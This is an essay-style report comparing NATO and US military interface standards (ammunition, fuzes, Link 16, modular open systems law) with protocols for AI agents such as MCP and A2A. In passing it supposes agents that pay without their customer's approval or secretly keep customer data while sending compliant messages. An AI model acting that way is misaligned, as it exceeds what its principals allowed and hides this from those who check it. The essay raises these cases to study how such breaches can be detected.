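# Military interface standards as a precedent for AI agent protocols, and whether an interface can be standardised without standardising design

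## What is an interface standard, and what would it mean to enforce one?

A 5.56 mm NATO rifle cartridge made in one country has to feed, fire and eject in rifles from Belgium, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. NATO does this largely by fixing the outside of the cartridge. *NATO Small Arms Ammunition Interchangeability via Direct Evidence Testing* (Pellegrino and Kirkman, 2011), written by two staff members of the alliance's North American ammunition test centre, describes the arrangement. For each calibre, the member states agree on drawings of the exterior dimensions of the cartridge and its case, plus performance requirements. They leave the manufacturing to the factories, and each government still buys to its own specification. By May 2011 NATO had qualified 22 different 5.56 mm designs under the one agreement.

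The cartridge drawing is an interface standard, a rule about how components connect or exchange information, which leaves their makers free to design the insides as they like. The agreement around it is a STANAG, short for NATO standardization agreement. NATO (2022) defines a STANAG as a record of member nations' agreement to apply a given standard, "in whole or in part, with or without reservation", so that their forces can work together. Those qualifications weaken it considerably. Each state decides for itself whether to ratify, and those that do undertake to comply "to the maximum extent possible". The agreement affects manufacturers only through what their own governments require. Even so, members have agreed hundreds of STANAGs, and the examples in NATO's *Standardization* (2022) range from air-to-air refuelling to formats for sharing intelligence.

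Software also has interface standards, and some recent ones connect AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through software, often over many steps. It might search a company's files, draft an order for spare parts and place it with a supplier. It does this by exchanging messages with tools, such as a database or a payment service, and sometimes with agents built by other firms. An agent protocol is an interface standard for those messages. Two prominent ones are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), through which agents find each other and delegate tasks. Both leave the model, its training and its instructions to whoever makes the agent, much as NATO leaves production methods to cartridge makers. NATO has divided responsibility this way since at least 1957, when members ratified the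 agreement on 7.62 mm ammunition, so there is a long record of what the approach can achieve.

### Five types of standard

The US Department of Defense has separate terms for standards that govern how things connect and standards that govern their internal design. *MIL-STD-962D*, its instructions for writing standards, lists five types, of which interface standards and design criteria standards matter most here. Of the others, test method standards set procedures for measuring or evaluating a product or process. Standard practices cover how to carry out non-manufacturing work that the government at least sometimes buys from private firms. Manufacturing process standards prescribe how to make something or what the process must achieve, and the department tells its staff to write them only in the rare cases when it alone has both the need and the knowledge.

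The Department of Defense defines an interface standard as one that specifies "the physical, functional, or military operational environment interface characteristics" of equipment to permit "interchangeability, interconnection, interoperability, compatibility, or communications". A design criteria standard specifies "military-unique design or functional criteria that must be adhered to" during development. By definition, these criteria "do not relate to" interface requirements.

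On paper, then, no rule can be both. In the foreword to the same document, the Department of Defense uses looser wording, describing design criteria, such as those for nuclear blast protection, safety and human factors, as "not primarily related" to matters such as interoperability. This wording fits practice better. For example, since the Second World War, designers have had to make fuzes, the devices that set off munitions' warheads, that arm only after sensing two independent conditions, such as the shock of firing and the spin of the shell. That rule governs the inside of the fuze, but the gun has to supply the shock and the spin, so the rule also affects the connection between them.

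### Interface, performance and design requirements

A standard is a document that can contain several kinds of requirement. The cartridge agreement includes interface requirements, which are its drawings, and performance requirements, which state a result the product must achieve whatever its design. A design requirement, by contrast, states how the maker must build the product or what it must contain.

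The Defense Standardization Program, the American office responsible for military standards, uses an engine to distinguish interface, design and performance requirements. A buyer who requires the engine to run on a particular fuel, even one with its own detailed specification, is setting an interface requirement, because the maker can use any design that burns the fuel. A buyer who requires certain materials, or components that follow detailed specifications, has started to design the engine. A performance requirement would be something like a minimum power output over a stated number of hours.

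A specification that states only the results a product must achieve still has to cover how the product connects to other equipment. A buyer may not care how an engine works, for example, but still needs it to bolt on to the aircraft. The Department of Defense's *Performance Specification Guide SD-15* treats interface requirements in much the same way whether the rest of the specification dictates the method or leaves it open.

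The boundary between performance and design requirements is less clear. Under the same Department of Defense guidance, a performance specification should not tie a contractor to specific materials, but it may prohibit some where the government has concerns about quality, reliability, safety or the environment. A ban on a material is effectively a design requirement. Unlike the other requirements in a performance specification, it may be impossible to check by measuring output, because an engine containing the banned material may run just as well as one without it.

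The US Department of Defense traces its preference for specifying results over methods to 1952, when its standardisation programme began. In June 1994, Defense Secretary William Perry added pressure to follow this preference by requiring officials to get a waiver before citing a detailed military specification.

### Fitting, working together and replacing

Interoperability is the ability of different systems to work together, while interchangeability is the ability to replace one product with another and get safe and similar results. Pellegrino and Kirkman define interchangeability strictly for ammunition, requiring that the items perform equally and that the user can swap them without alteration, which on the battlefield includes not having to adjust the weapon or its sights.

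A civilian case shows that parts can fit together and still be unsafe to use together. The 5.56 mm NATO cartridge and the 223 Remington, a commercial round, have identical or near-identical dimensions, according to SAAMI's *Generally Accepted Firearms and Ammunition Interchangeability* (2021). SAAMI is the American institute through which makers of sporting firearms and ammunition write their standards. But firing the military round in a barrel marked for 223 Remington is unsafe. SAAMI's *Faqs* explains that the commercial barrel has a shorter throat, the stretch ahead of the cartridge before the rifling begins, and the military round can build up higher pressure there, enough to injure or kill. The commercial round, however, is safe in a chamber that meets the military specification.

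So the two rounds are substitutes in one weapon but not in the other, and measuring only the cartridges would not reveal this. Software has the same problem. Suppose two AI travel agents accept an identical message asking for a seat on a flight. One holds the seat for a day and the other buys it. A customer's own agent can work with either, so both are interoperable with it, but swapping one for the other could cost somebody the price of a ticket.

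### Four levels at which a requirement can sit

With both the travel agents and the two cartridges, the parts fit, but something went wrong at a deeper level. It helps to separate four levels, from the outermost to the innermost.

The outermost level is physical fit or, in software, message format. Examples are the exterior dimensions of a cartridge and a rule that every payment request must contain fields for the amount, currency and recipient in a set notation. An inspector can check compliance with a gauge or a short program, without knowing what the cartridge or the payment is for.

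A standard can also define the meaning of what passes across an interface. Two NATO ships may fly signal flags of exactly the right shape and colour while their crews attach different messages to them. In software, an amount field containing 500 can be correctly formatted while one side reads it as dollars and the other as cents. A standard can define the unit, but a message in the wrong unit looks the same as a correct one, and only somebody who knows what the sender meant to pay can tell them apart.

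A further level is behaviour over a sequence of exchanges, where each step can be correct but the whole wrong. For air-to-air refuelling, NATO standardises procedures as well as equipment, because even when their fittings match, a tanker and a receiving aircraft must approach, connect, pass fuel and separate in an order that both crews expect. The software counterpart is a rule that an agent must obtain its customer's approval before it pays. An agent that skipped approval could still send a payment message with the correct format and meaning, so an observer would need a record of the exchange to detect the breach.

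The innermost level is internal construction, and fuzes show why armed forces care about it. Redington (2024), in *Proving Fuze Safety*, a set of US Army slides, puts the principle bluntly: safety "cannot be inspected in; It must be designed in". Under the American fuze standard the acceptable probability that a fuze arms before launch is one in a million. Suppose a fuze has two safety features and each fails once in a thousand times. If the failures are independent, the probabilities multiply and the fuze meets the target:

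1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

If both features depend on the same small component, and that component fails once in a thousand times, the fuze is a thousand times more dangerous than the target allows. From outside, it looks the same as a fuze whose features are independent. Bulk testing is a poor way to tell them apart, because a tester would need about three million trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in a million. The service boards that review fuzes therefore require what Redington calls "intimate knowledge of how the fuze works", and makers cannot keep parts of the design secret from them.

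For an AI agent, a rule at this level might forbid keeping copies of a customer's data after finishing a task. An agent that obeys the rule can send and receive exactly the same messages as one that quietly stores everything.

### What enforcing a standard involves

Writing a rule at any of these levels does not enforce it, and institutions differ widely in how much they do beyond writing. SAAMI publishes voluntary standards but does not approve or certify products or run independent tests. It refers shooters who ask whether a product complies to the manufacturer. NATO goes much further with its ammunition. It tests the designs, and ammunition that fails a production test loses its official symbol of interchangeability.

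Enforcing an interface standard covers three tasks that can be done separately. One is detecting a breach. For a physical product, this usually takes a conformance test, which checks whether a single product follows the standard. For messages, the natural tool is a gateway, which is software placed at the interface that inspects what passes and can log or block it. For example, a gateway can catch a payment request with a missing field before it goes through.

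Detecting a breach does not show who is responsible for it. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the fault may lie with the firm that built the agent, the customer who instructed it, a tool that returned a false account number, or another agent that passed on the job. Tracing the bad message to the responsible party requires, at the very least, reliable identities and records. This is easier with ammunition, because each cartridge comes from one factory. Where several manufacturers produce the same design, NATO requires a separate sample from each, so testers can trace a failure to its manufacturer.

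Then somebody has to impose a consequence, which can range from a rejected message to exclusion from a market, a claim for damages or a criminal charge. Attribution and consequences can each occur without the other. A gateway may block a request without anyone learning why the agent made it, and a customer may know exactly which company's agent caused the loss but have no contract with that company and no law to invoke.

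How much of a standard can be enforced depends on what the enforcer has access to. An inspector with a gauge can measure a cartridge's dimensions, a NATO test officer can fire it from several rifles at high and low temperatures, and a fuze board can examine a fuze's logic diagrams. Firms that connect their systems to other companies' agents often have less access than any of these, because the agent runs on someone else's computers and they see only its messages. They can send it test requests and check the replies, but they cannot be sure that the same agent will be answering at that address tomorrow.

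For agent protocols, that position raises the question of which of the four levels (message format, meaning, behaviour and internal construction) someone who sees only the interface can enforce.

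## What happened when military equipment was standardised mainly at the interface?

Armed forces have standardised the interfaces of many kinds of equipment, but they have varied widely in how much they checked beyond the connection. NATO tests each rifle cartridge design that a member submits for approval and samples it again in production. For 155 mm artillery, members agreed on the connections and left the testing to each country. When Ukraine used guns and ammunition from different members together, some combinations that fitted missed their targets, and others damaged guns or killed crews. The US Air Force and Navy followed the same standard for Link 16, a radio network that aircraft, ships and ground units use to exchange data, but still could not control each other's fighters over it in the 1990–91 Gulf War.

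In European Security & Defence in January 2026, Osman Tasman, a former secretary to the NATO group responsible for army equipment, listed four things that NATO needs to standardise before soldiers can swap ammunition. Form and fit covers whether the round goes into the chamber. Functioning and firing safety covers whether the projectile survives the launch, the fuze arms properly and the weapon withstands the pressure. Delivery and accuracy covers whether the round reaches the target and has the intended effect, and handling and logistics covers whether people can safely transport, store and dispose of it. Only form and fit is purely a matter of how the round connects to the weapon. NATO's standards cover all four for the 7.62 mm rifle round, but they cover only form and fit for some munitions, and other munitions have no dedicated standard.

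### Rifle cartridges

NATO runs two regional test centres, one in the United Kingdom and one in the United States, for ammunition up to 40 mm. A government sends in a cartridge design, and one of the centres, or a national laboratory that NATO has certified, puts it through a common set of tests. NATO's (2020) test manual has 752 pages of methods, equipment and inspection procedures. A design that passes gets a NATO design number and an official declaration that it is interchangeable. The interchangeability symbol goes on the ammunition, usually on the crates.

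After that, the maker has to submit a production sample every year, and again whenever production resumes after a break. Makers that stay out of the scheme cannot sell standard small-arms rounds to the ammunition partnership run by NATO's procurement agency, which buys them only if NATO has qualified the design.

Tasman considers the scheme very successful and attributes the remaining problems to occasional non-compliance by some countries. He wrote the article with contributions from the chairs and staff of NATO's ammunition committees, so the scheme's administrators are partly assessing their own work. Under the scheme, countries may skip qualification for training rounds or rounds for purely national use. One member's rifles may not fire the 5.56 mm round that another's do, as the European Defence Agency's *Standardisation* points out. Even after testing, soldiers may lack permission to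 share ammunition. NATO Review's *Turning standard ammunition into sharable ammunition* (2023) reported that the alliance's multinational battlegroups still needed help turning verified interchangeability into national policies that would let them train and operate with common ammunition.

The scheme's tests measure results, so a maker is free to choose its cartridge design before approval. It is much less free to change the design afterwards, because NATO approves that particular design rather than a general ability to produce good cartridges. The yearly samples serve to check that the factory is still making the approved design, and Tasman warns that deviations from it can have "severe consequences".

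This arrangement falls between an interface standard and a design standard. NATO does not have to specify anything inside the cartridge, but it does need repeated access to the product. Each sample shows only what the factory was making at the time, so a change in the powder between samples could go unnoticed for months, and a change that affected nothing the tests and inspections cover might never be found. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to test and approve one version, then retest regularly in case its maker had replaced the model behind the same address.

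### 155 mm artillery

Ukraine's guns in 2022 were largely 152 mm, a calibre incompatible with NATO's 155 mm. Its allies sent American M777, British AS-90, French Caesar and German PzH2000 howitzers, among others, along with ammunition parts from many countries, which became mixed in Ukraine's supply system. Immediately after the first deliveries, Ukrainian gunners began sending photographs of the parts to NATO and national headquarters, asking whether they could fire a particular projectile with a particular charge and fuze from the gun they had. Experts could answer only if some country had tested the combination and reported it, though they could sometimes make an approximate judgement.

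Nobody had tested most of the combinations because there were too many. A rifle cartridge arrives assembled, but artillery ammunition comes as a projectile, a fuze, a propelling charge and a primer. The number of possible combinations is the product of the number of models of each part and the number of guns. Suppose, leaving out primers, that an army has ten types of gun, twenty projectiles, fifteen fuzes and twenty charges:

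10 × 20 × 15 × 20 = 60,000

The quantities in this example are invented, but the total is realistic. A NATO staff study of five main artillery-producing countries counted more than 60,000 theoretical combinations, and Tasman expects millions for all members and partners. In the example, one new projectile adds 3,000 combinations. By contrast, testing all 22 of the 5.56 mm designs that NATO had qualified by 2011 in, say, five rifles would take 110 pairings. Many artillery combinations are obviously pointless, such as a long-range projectile in an old gun, but for many others nobody can tell without firing them.

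NATO has no central scheme for large calibres like the one for rifles. The main reason is cost, but results from open-air firing are also hard to repeat, and it is difficult to pick one gun as the reference for all the others. Instead, each country certifies the combinations it buys and reports the results. NATO compiles these in a document known as AOP-29 but issues no certificate of its own. Countries often repeat tests that a combination has already passed in another member country, because their own regulations require it. The edition of AOP-29 in use when the war began was of limited help to Ukraine because it did not cover systems that entered service after the mid-1990s.

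Eric Johnson, a US Army artillery officer who advised Ukrainian forces in 2024 and 2025, describes for the Modern War Institute at West Point a failure involving fuze setters, devices that program a shell's fuze electronically before firing. NATO standardises the fuzes' identification codes, the message format, the signal sensitivity and the power levels. Ukrainian crews nevertheless found that their American setters could not program fuzes from another NATO country. Both products complied with the standard, but it did not ensure that every setter held a complete list of fuzes. Nobody had added that fuze type to the American setter's software, and the manufacturer would have had to issue an update.

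His other example is more dangerous. The M107 high-explosive shell, which the US Army approved in 1958, cannot safely withstand some of the more powerful propelling charges introduced since. A newer American charge comes in packs of five increments, but crews can safely fire the M107 with only four. Each part complies with its standard, and only the combination is dangerous. Johnson reports that unsafe combinations have damaged equipment in many recorded cases and killed crew members in some. Ukraine's forces have since drawn up a table of combinations known to be safe.

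An interface standard could deal with some of this. NATO could, for instance, require makers to mark every shell with the strongest charge it can take, so that crews could check the limit without knowing how the shell is built. Someone would still have to establish each shell's limit by testing or from the maker's data, and crews would have to trust the marking.

Part of the problem is commercial. Admiral Rob Bauer, then head of NATO's military committee, told Siebold of Reuters that 14 nations had reserved the right to deviate from the 155 mm standard, which he said meant 14 different types of ammunition. He compared arms makers to printer companies that earn their money from ink, because a gun that accepts only its maker's shells forces the owner to keep buying them. He also said the price of a shell had risen from 2,000 euros before the invasion of Ukraine to 8,000. This increase is weak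 evidence that the deviations raised costs, since the war had also sharply increased demand.

Bauer's comparison suggests that the shells physically do not fit, but experts in a later Reuters report said that all Western guns can use the various 155 mm rounds if crews allow for the differences between them, according to a summary by Andreikovets, a journalist at the Ukrainian outlet Babel. However, Tasman says that guarantee and maintenance contracts often permit only certain types and brands of ammunition. A manufacturer can therefore follow the NATO dimensions exactly and still use a warranty clause to keep competitors out.

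Ukraine tested 155 mm standardisation more severely than NATO had planned for. It had 17 types of howitzer and nearly 50 models of high-explosive shell, which makes roughly 850 pairings before counting different charges and fuzes. An army that buys one type of gun and certifies its own ammunition for it may never face the compatibility problems this can create. AI agents that connect over an open protocol are closer to Ukraine's position, because nobody has approved the pairings in advance.

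### Why a shell that fits can still miss

Artillery crews usually fire at targets they cannot see. They work out the angle and the charge from firing tables, which give the expected flight for a particular combination of gun and ammunition. The simplest formula for the range of a projectile, which ignores the air, shows why small differences matter:

range = v² × sin(2θ) / g

Here v is the shell's speed as it leaves the barrel, θ is the angle of the barrel and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Because the formula squares the speed, a shell that leaves the barrel 0.1% too slowly loses about 0.2% of its range, or 40 metres on a 20-kilometre shot. Air resistance complicates the real calculation, but errors of this size are realistic. The experts in the Reuters report spoke of misses by tens of metres when crews fail to allow for the type of shell.

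A shell's speed depends on the efficiency of the propellant, the weight of the shell and fuze, and the wear on the barrel. Two shells with identical outside dimensions can differ in weight. If the first round misses, the crew uses more shells, the enemy has time to move and the gun stays exposed for longer. The Modern War Institute article therefore counts guns and shells as truly interoperable only when a battery can hit accurately with its first round of another country's ammunition.

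An accurate firing table takes a long time to develop, and the US Army office that produces them needs technical data from the countries that made the gun or the shell. The manufacturer often owns these data and has commercial reasons to withhold them. Makers agree to NATO's interface standard partly because it leaves the inside of the product to them, but users then need to know how the inside behaves.

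Ukrainian crews without the makers' data use fire-control software called Kropyva to estimate a firing table from two or three test shots at maximum range. The crew enters where the shells landed, and the software predicts the settings for closer targets. This method requires no knowledge of the shell's design, only measurements of how it performs. The estimate is reliable only for the conditions of the test, including the wind, the temperature and the state of the barrel, but Johnson recommends it as better than having no data. For the longer term he wants NATO countries to standardise the ballistic behaviour of their shells, partly by producing them jointly and releasing technical specifications, which would go well beyond an interface standard.

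### Tank guns

NATO also had standards for 105 mm and 120 mm tank guns, which covered form, fit and some basic tests. NATO's 57-page *Manual of Proof and Inspection Procedures (MOPI)* (1993) supplemented the 120 mm standard and set out the qualification tests for checking whether members' rounds were interoperable. NATO cancelled the tank gun standards more than a decade ago. They had become obsolete, and some countries saw them as an obstacle to innovation.

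The objection is plausible, because a fixed cartridge shape limits how much propellant a designer can use, and armies wanted rounds that could defeat better armour. But Tasman reports it only as the opinion of some countries, and cancelling the standards did not settle whether they were right. After the experience of Ukraine, NATO began studies on updating the standards. The case does show that fixing only the connection and a few tests can still restrict design, because the outside of a product limits what a maker can put inside it.

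### The Link 16 check-in failure

Data links raise the same issues without any physical parts. *The Role of Standards in Fostering Capability Evolution* (Schmid, Triezenberg and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Pentagon by the American research organisation RAND, examines two military data standards, one of which is Link 16. It draws on interviews with engineers, programme managers and the officials who maintain the standards.

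Link 16 divides each second into 128 time slots and assigns them to the participants, so they can take turns broadcasting without a central station. The American military standard MIL-STD-6016 defines the messages, which can report an aircraft's position and identity, for example. In a mid-1990s trial with more than 12,000 sorties, F-15C fighters with Link 16 outperformed those with only voice radio by a factor of 2.6.

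During the 1980s the Army, Navy and Air Force each implemented the message standard in their own way. An engineer who worked on the standard at the time told RAND that there was "almost a tacit agreement" to write disputed passages ambiguously, so that each service could interpret them as it liked. One result was that the services differed on check-in, the procedure by which an aircraft joins the network. The Air Force treated it as optional, and in practice its aircraft never checked in, while the Navy treated it as mandatory and its control systems expected every aircraft to check in.

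When the two services then fought together in the Gulf, Air Force fighters did not check in, so Navy controllers could not direct them. AWACS, the Air Force's airborne radar and control aircraft, could direct Air Force fighters but not the Navy's F-14s. The RAND study attributes these problems to the services' different treatment of check-in. That clearly explains the Navy's difficulty, but it is less obvious why AWACS could not control the F-14s, since the Navy required its own aircraft to check in.

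Neither service had plainly broken the standard, because its wording allowed both interpretations. Both services' equipment could therefore have passed a conformance test based on that wording, but testing an Air Force fighter with a Navy controller would have exposed the fault. The engineer said that most development tests followed scripts that made success likely, and that the standard improved dramatically only after the services had used it in real operations. The Pentagon eventually rewrote the standard to remove the ambiguities behind the failure.

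The check-in rule was deliberately vague so that everyone could accept the document at once. A precise rule would have forced at least one service to change its equipment. The vagueness later caused problems in the field for people who had taken no part in the compromise. NATO's agreement on 155 mm ammunition reached a similar result openly, by letting 14 nations record their right to deviate.

The two failures need different remedies, however. The services could fix the check-in problem by tightening the interface standard, without anyone looking inside a radio or an aircraft, because the fault lay in the exchange. Tighter dimensions for a 155 mm shell would not help it hit the target, because the miss comes from how the shell flies. An interface rule can settle who must send which message and when, but it does much less to improve how well each side uses the messages.

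The accounts of the tacit agreement, the failure in the Gulf and the flaws in testing all come from a single interview, conducted about thirty years after the war. The RAND researchers themselves say there is only anecdotal evidence that the standard's writers wrote it to suit different services.

### A 14,000-page standard and a 107-page one

The Link 16 message standard now runs to more than 14,000 pages, nearly twice the length of an edition several revisions earlier. The other RAND case, STANAG 4607, defines a format for data from radars that detect vehicles and people moving on the ground. It takes up 107 pages, plus 301 for its implementation guide. The comparison is not quite fair, because STANAG 4607 covers one kind of sensor while Link 16 serves fighters, ships, missile defences and ground stations, and each Link 16 implementer uses only a small part of the document.

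STANAG 4607 also grew out of the Gulf War. The American surveillance aircraft Joint STARS could send its radar data only to certain Army ground stations, in a format that belonged to its main contractor. Commanders wanted to use the data more widely, for example to find the vehicles that launched Iraq's Scud missiles. In 1998 the Pentagon asked the Air Force to develop a common format, and that effort merged with a NATO one. The drafting team began by listing the data that existing and planned systems would need to send and receive. Participants in a 2004 trial in The Hague found mistakes, including conflicting descriptions of how to give coordinates, and the team corrected them. NATO published the first edition in 2005.

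The standard divides radar data into segments, but it does not prescribe how a radar collects the data or which network carries them. A simple system can take the few segments it needs and ignore the rest. When NATO members began to launch radar satellites, the format's way of recording an aircraft's position was not accurate enough for a satellite. The custodians of the standard added new segments for satellites, which left the aircraft data unchanged. If they had changed the meaning of existing segments instead, recipients would have had to know which type of sensor had sent the data before they could interpret them.

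Schmid and colleagues call this extensibility, and they also found it in Link 16, where the designers reserved unspecified message types for later use. One class of Link 16 messages is exempt from some of the interoperability rules, so a service can try an idea before proposing it to the others. Both standards also have a public procedure for changes, which can be slow. Small additions to Link 16, such as a label for a new type of aircraft, take little time, but larger changes often take years. The Pentagon had to make hundreds of pages of changes to add weapons that can receive new targets in flight.

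Old rules are very hard to remove. One engineer complained that Link 16 still contained rules from the mid-1970s that he considered obsolete, because somebody had implemented each rule and would argue against changing it. Services can also adopt revisions at different times, so two versions of a standard may be in use at once. Link 16 has survived largely because so many aircraft and ships already carry it. The researchers conclude that such network effects can far outweigh the quality of a standard's design, but that a poor design can lock users in and make further development impossible.

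RAND also found that standardising data had encouraged innovation, while standardising the means of carrying data had hindered it. Link 16 standardised both, and its parts were so entangled that one engineer called it "a pile of spaghetti". Engineers have had to work around this, for instance by packing internet traffic inside Link 16 messages. The Air Force's research laboratory built a database of radar recordings in a common format, STANAG 4607, and gave developers free software tools for using them. Analysts used the recordings to follow vehicles back in time from the site of a roadside bomb, a use the standard's drafters had not had in mind. About 3,300 people were using the data at the time of the study.

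It is uncertain how far these findings apply to other standards. The researchers deliberately chose two successes and state that they make no causal claims, so standards that failed may have had the same features. Their list of failures includes the Pentagon's attempt in the 1980s to make contractors use one programming language, Ada, which never spread far beyond some military programmes. That requirement governed how software was built, so it was closer to a design standard than an interface standard. Its failure suggests that even a dominant buyer cannot make a standard succeed just by ordering its use.

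The two data standards also place different demands on their users. A ground station that receives a radar recording can analyse it in its own way and discard detections that look wrong, but a controller directing a fighter depends on the aircraft responding as expected. A common format was therefore enough for much useful work with radar recordings, while directing fighters also required agreed behaviour. Agent protocols have to support both kinds of use, because an agent may use a tool to look up a price or to place an order.

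### What NATO changed in 2025 and 2026

NATO's leaders had acknowledged the problem before 2025. Ahead of their Washington summit in July 2024, an unnamed NATO representative told Reuters that standardisation had proved "good on paper, but not so good on the battlefield". In the industrial pledge that followed, NATO members promised to update standards faster and implement them at home, and called implementation "the prerequisite for interoperability, and for interchangeability of munitions". NATO (2025) updated its production plan in February 2025 and kept interoperability and the standardisation of equipment among the plan's aims.

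The more concrete changes for artillery concern testing and records. The committee responsible for AOP-29 increased testing of the most common systems and began collecting data from Ukraine. It planned to replace the old compilation before the end of 2025 with a digital edition that it could keep up to date. NATO is also working on an Ammunition Recognition Programme, under which members would accept each other's certificates instead of repeating the tests, and is setting up a centre in Slovakia to add capacity for testing large calibres. These measures do more to address the weaknesses that the war in Ukraine exposed than another agreement on dimensions would. Implementation remains voluntary, however, and Tasman still lists national certification rules and restrictive contracts among the obstacles. He would like more flexible contracts, and exercises in which allied units swap ammunition.

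In July 2026 NATO adopted a strategy for working with industry (NATO, 2026). One of the strategy's three objectives is innovation and interoperability. NATO left specific actions, responsibilities and deadlines to a later implementation plan.

In November 2026, Shephard's *NATO looks for answers to overcome standards hurdles and improve procurement* reported that the alliance was looking to AI to connect its members' different command systems, potentially faster than its standards committees could. Linking these systems across nations had been a key feature of part of a NATO demonstration the previous month. Software that translates between systems might spare members years of negotiation over a common format. But when two forces mean different things by the same message, someone still has to discover the difference, and the Air Force and the Navy did so only through a war.

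## How does US law require open interfaces in weapons, and is it obeyed?

NATO lets its members implement its standards as they see fit. The United States has gone further with its own weapons. Since 2019, federal law has required the Pentagon to design its largest new programmes around open interfaces, under what the law calls a modular open system approach (MOSA). Weapons are built from separable parts with defined interfaces, so that the government can replace an aircraft's radar or engine, and buy the replacement from a different firm, without redesigning the rest of the aircraft.

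### The duty and its exceptions

Three consecutive sections of the U.S. Code contain the main rules. Section 4401 requires officials to use a modular open system approach "to the maximum extent practicable" when designing any major programme that the Pentagon approved for technology or system development after 1 January 2019. In 2021 Congress extended this requirement to other defence acquisition programmes.

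To qualify, the design must divide the weapon into modules joined by defined interfaces and let the government add, remove or replace modules over the weapon's life. This must bring some benefit, such as lower cost or faster upgrades. The programme must also follow the general rules on technical data rights, and its interfaces must be verified. They pass if they comply with "widely supported and consensus-based standards", where suitable ones exist, or if the contractor delivers them with a set of files and documents listed in section 804 of the 2021 defence authorization act, the annual law that sets defence policy.

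Section 4402 of the U.S. Code, *Requirement to Address Modular Open System Approach*, requires a major programme to address this in its documents. The acquisition strategy must separate the main platform from its major components and identify which components the government expects to change later. The request for proposals must list the minimum set of major components. Before system development can begin, the responsible official must determine in writing either that the programme has clearly defined its interfaces and the government has arranged to obtain the "appropriate and necessary" intellectual property rights in them, or that a modular open approach is not practicable. None of the three sections defines "practicable".

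Congress sets no rule here for the inside of a module, but the duty is still partly a design rule, because someone has to decide where one module ends and the next begins. NATO didn't face that decision with rifle ammunition, since a cartridge and a rifle are already separate objects. In a missile, the guidance and propulsion may share a housing, wiring and software, so separating them changes how the maker builds the missile. *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warns that programmes that do not design around module boundaries from the beginning will pay for rework later or miss the benefits.

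### What contractors have to deliver

Section 804 first requires the government's programme officer to identify a weapon's modules, the information that should pass between them, such as tracking data, and the purpose of the exchange, such as fire control. The officer also specifies which modules should communicate by default, including modules of other weapons.

New contracts must then require the contractor to deliver three things for each relevant interface: a machine-readable description of its syntax, a machine-readable mapping from the interface to a standard or interface already on file, and documentation of what each field means. Suppose a radar sends a target's height to a fire-control computer. The syntax file might show that the seventh field of the message is a whole number from 0 to 60,000. The mapping might show that multiplying this number by 0.3048 gives the altitude field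 of an existing standard that uses metres. The documentation would explain that the height is measured from sea level, not from the ground. An engineer who had only the syntax file could build a connection that passed every format check but gave the computer the wrong height.

This extends the legal requirement beyond message format to meaning, but Congress did not mention the order in which systems must exchange messages. A contractor could deliver all three items for a fighter's radio without specifying whether the fighter checks in before it expects orders. That ambiguity in Link 16 kept Navy controllers from directing Air Force fighters in 1991.

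The files go into repositories, from which the Pentagon can give access to other authorised firms. Those firms may not pass the files on, so the interfaces are open to approved suppliers but not to the public. When GAO reviewed the repositories in 2024, each military department had built one, but none was far advanced. Navy officials thought theirs met the minimum requirements and said the law was vague about what it should contain. The Air Force had a first version but was short of money for it, and the Army's depended on staff in several separate offices. Pentagon engineering officials feared that without common file formats, programmes would be unable to use one another's data.

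### The December 2025 change

Until December 2025, section 4403 of the U.S. Code, *Requirements relating to availability of major system interfaces*, required the heads of the military departments to ensure that major interfaces incorporated commercial and other consensus-based standards "to the maximum extent practicable". Congress replaced that duty in section 1832 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026. The department heads must now ensure that the interfaces are "adequately designated and defined" and come with the documentation a third party needs to integrate its own components.

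Congress also removed consensus standards from section 4402's check before system development, which now refers back to the general duty in section 4401. The definition in section 4401 still allows both routes to verification, so following a consensus standard remains one accepted way to comply, but Congress no longer prefers it.

The new wording is close to a performance requirement, since compliance depends on whether an outsider can connect a component, whichever document the designer followed. That suits weapons for which no good standard exists, and programmes need not adopt a poor standard just because a committee agreed on it. The drawback is extra work for suppliers that sell to several programmes. A radio maker can offer the same radio for five aircraft that follow one standard. If each aircraft has its own well-documented interface, the maker can still compete for all five, but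 has to adapt the radio five times. Most web services already work this way, each with its own documented interface, and agent protocols such as MCP spare developers much of the repeated work.

The final text was milder than the Senate's proposal. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY2026 NDAA Executive Summary* describes a draft requiring non-proprietary, machine-readable interfaces "without specifying consensus-based standards". Field (2025), in *An Industry Guide to the FY2026 NDAA*, attributes much the same requirement to the final act. But the word "non-proprietary" appears in none of the three sections as amended, which could allow a contractor to own an interface, provided the contractor documents it.

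The rules may change again. The House and Senate armed services committees both reported their defense authorization bills for fiscal 2027 on 15 June 2026. The draft put to the House committee, *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman Mark*, included a section on the modular approach and rights in technical data.

### Who owns the interface

Documentation helps a third party only if the government may share it, so the law depends on data rights as much as on engineering. Congress called for regulations on these rights in 2011, 2016 and 2021. Officials began drafting in 2012 and were still working on a proposed rule in October 2024. Part of the delay came from a three-year freeze on data rights cases, which the Pentagon and industry had agreed to. Industry groups also objected that the Pentagon wanted to make programmes buy more rights than they needed. GAO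 concluded that until the rules are final, programme offices may struggle to do what Congress asked.

In 2025 Congress considered strengthening the government's data rights and adding a "right to repair", which would have given the armed forces more of the information they need to maintain equipment themselves. It dropped the repair provisions after manufacturers objected, according to Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, a guide for procurement lawyers. The act instead requires the Pentagon to track what technical data its contracts entitle it to, find the gaps and negotiate with contractors to fill them. In the accompanying statement, the negotiators blamed the gaps on the Pentagon's planning early in each programme and its poor management of the data it had bought, rather than on the law.

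Contracts often cover both interface data and repair data, but the two are different. A supplier needs to know the plug, the voltage and the messages to connect a new radio, while a depot needs to know what is inside the old one to repair it. A contractor can disclose the interface data and keep the repair data secret, although users sometimes also need to know what is inside, as gunners did with 155 mm shells.

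### Fourteen programmes out of twenty

GAO's 2025 review covered 20 programmes that started after Congress passed the original requirement in 2016. Fourteen reported using a modular open approach to at least some extent, including five of the nine largest programmes and nine of the 11 on a faster track of up to five years. All six Army programmes were among the 14.

These figures do not amount to a compliance rate of 70%, because some of the six programmes that opted out had a legal or practical reason. The Navy awarded the contract for its hypersonic missile in December 2018, before any requirement applied to fast-track programmes. The Space Force planned only two weather satellites and saw little benefit in making them easy to upgrade, since their parts would not be replaced in orbit.

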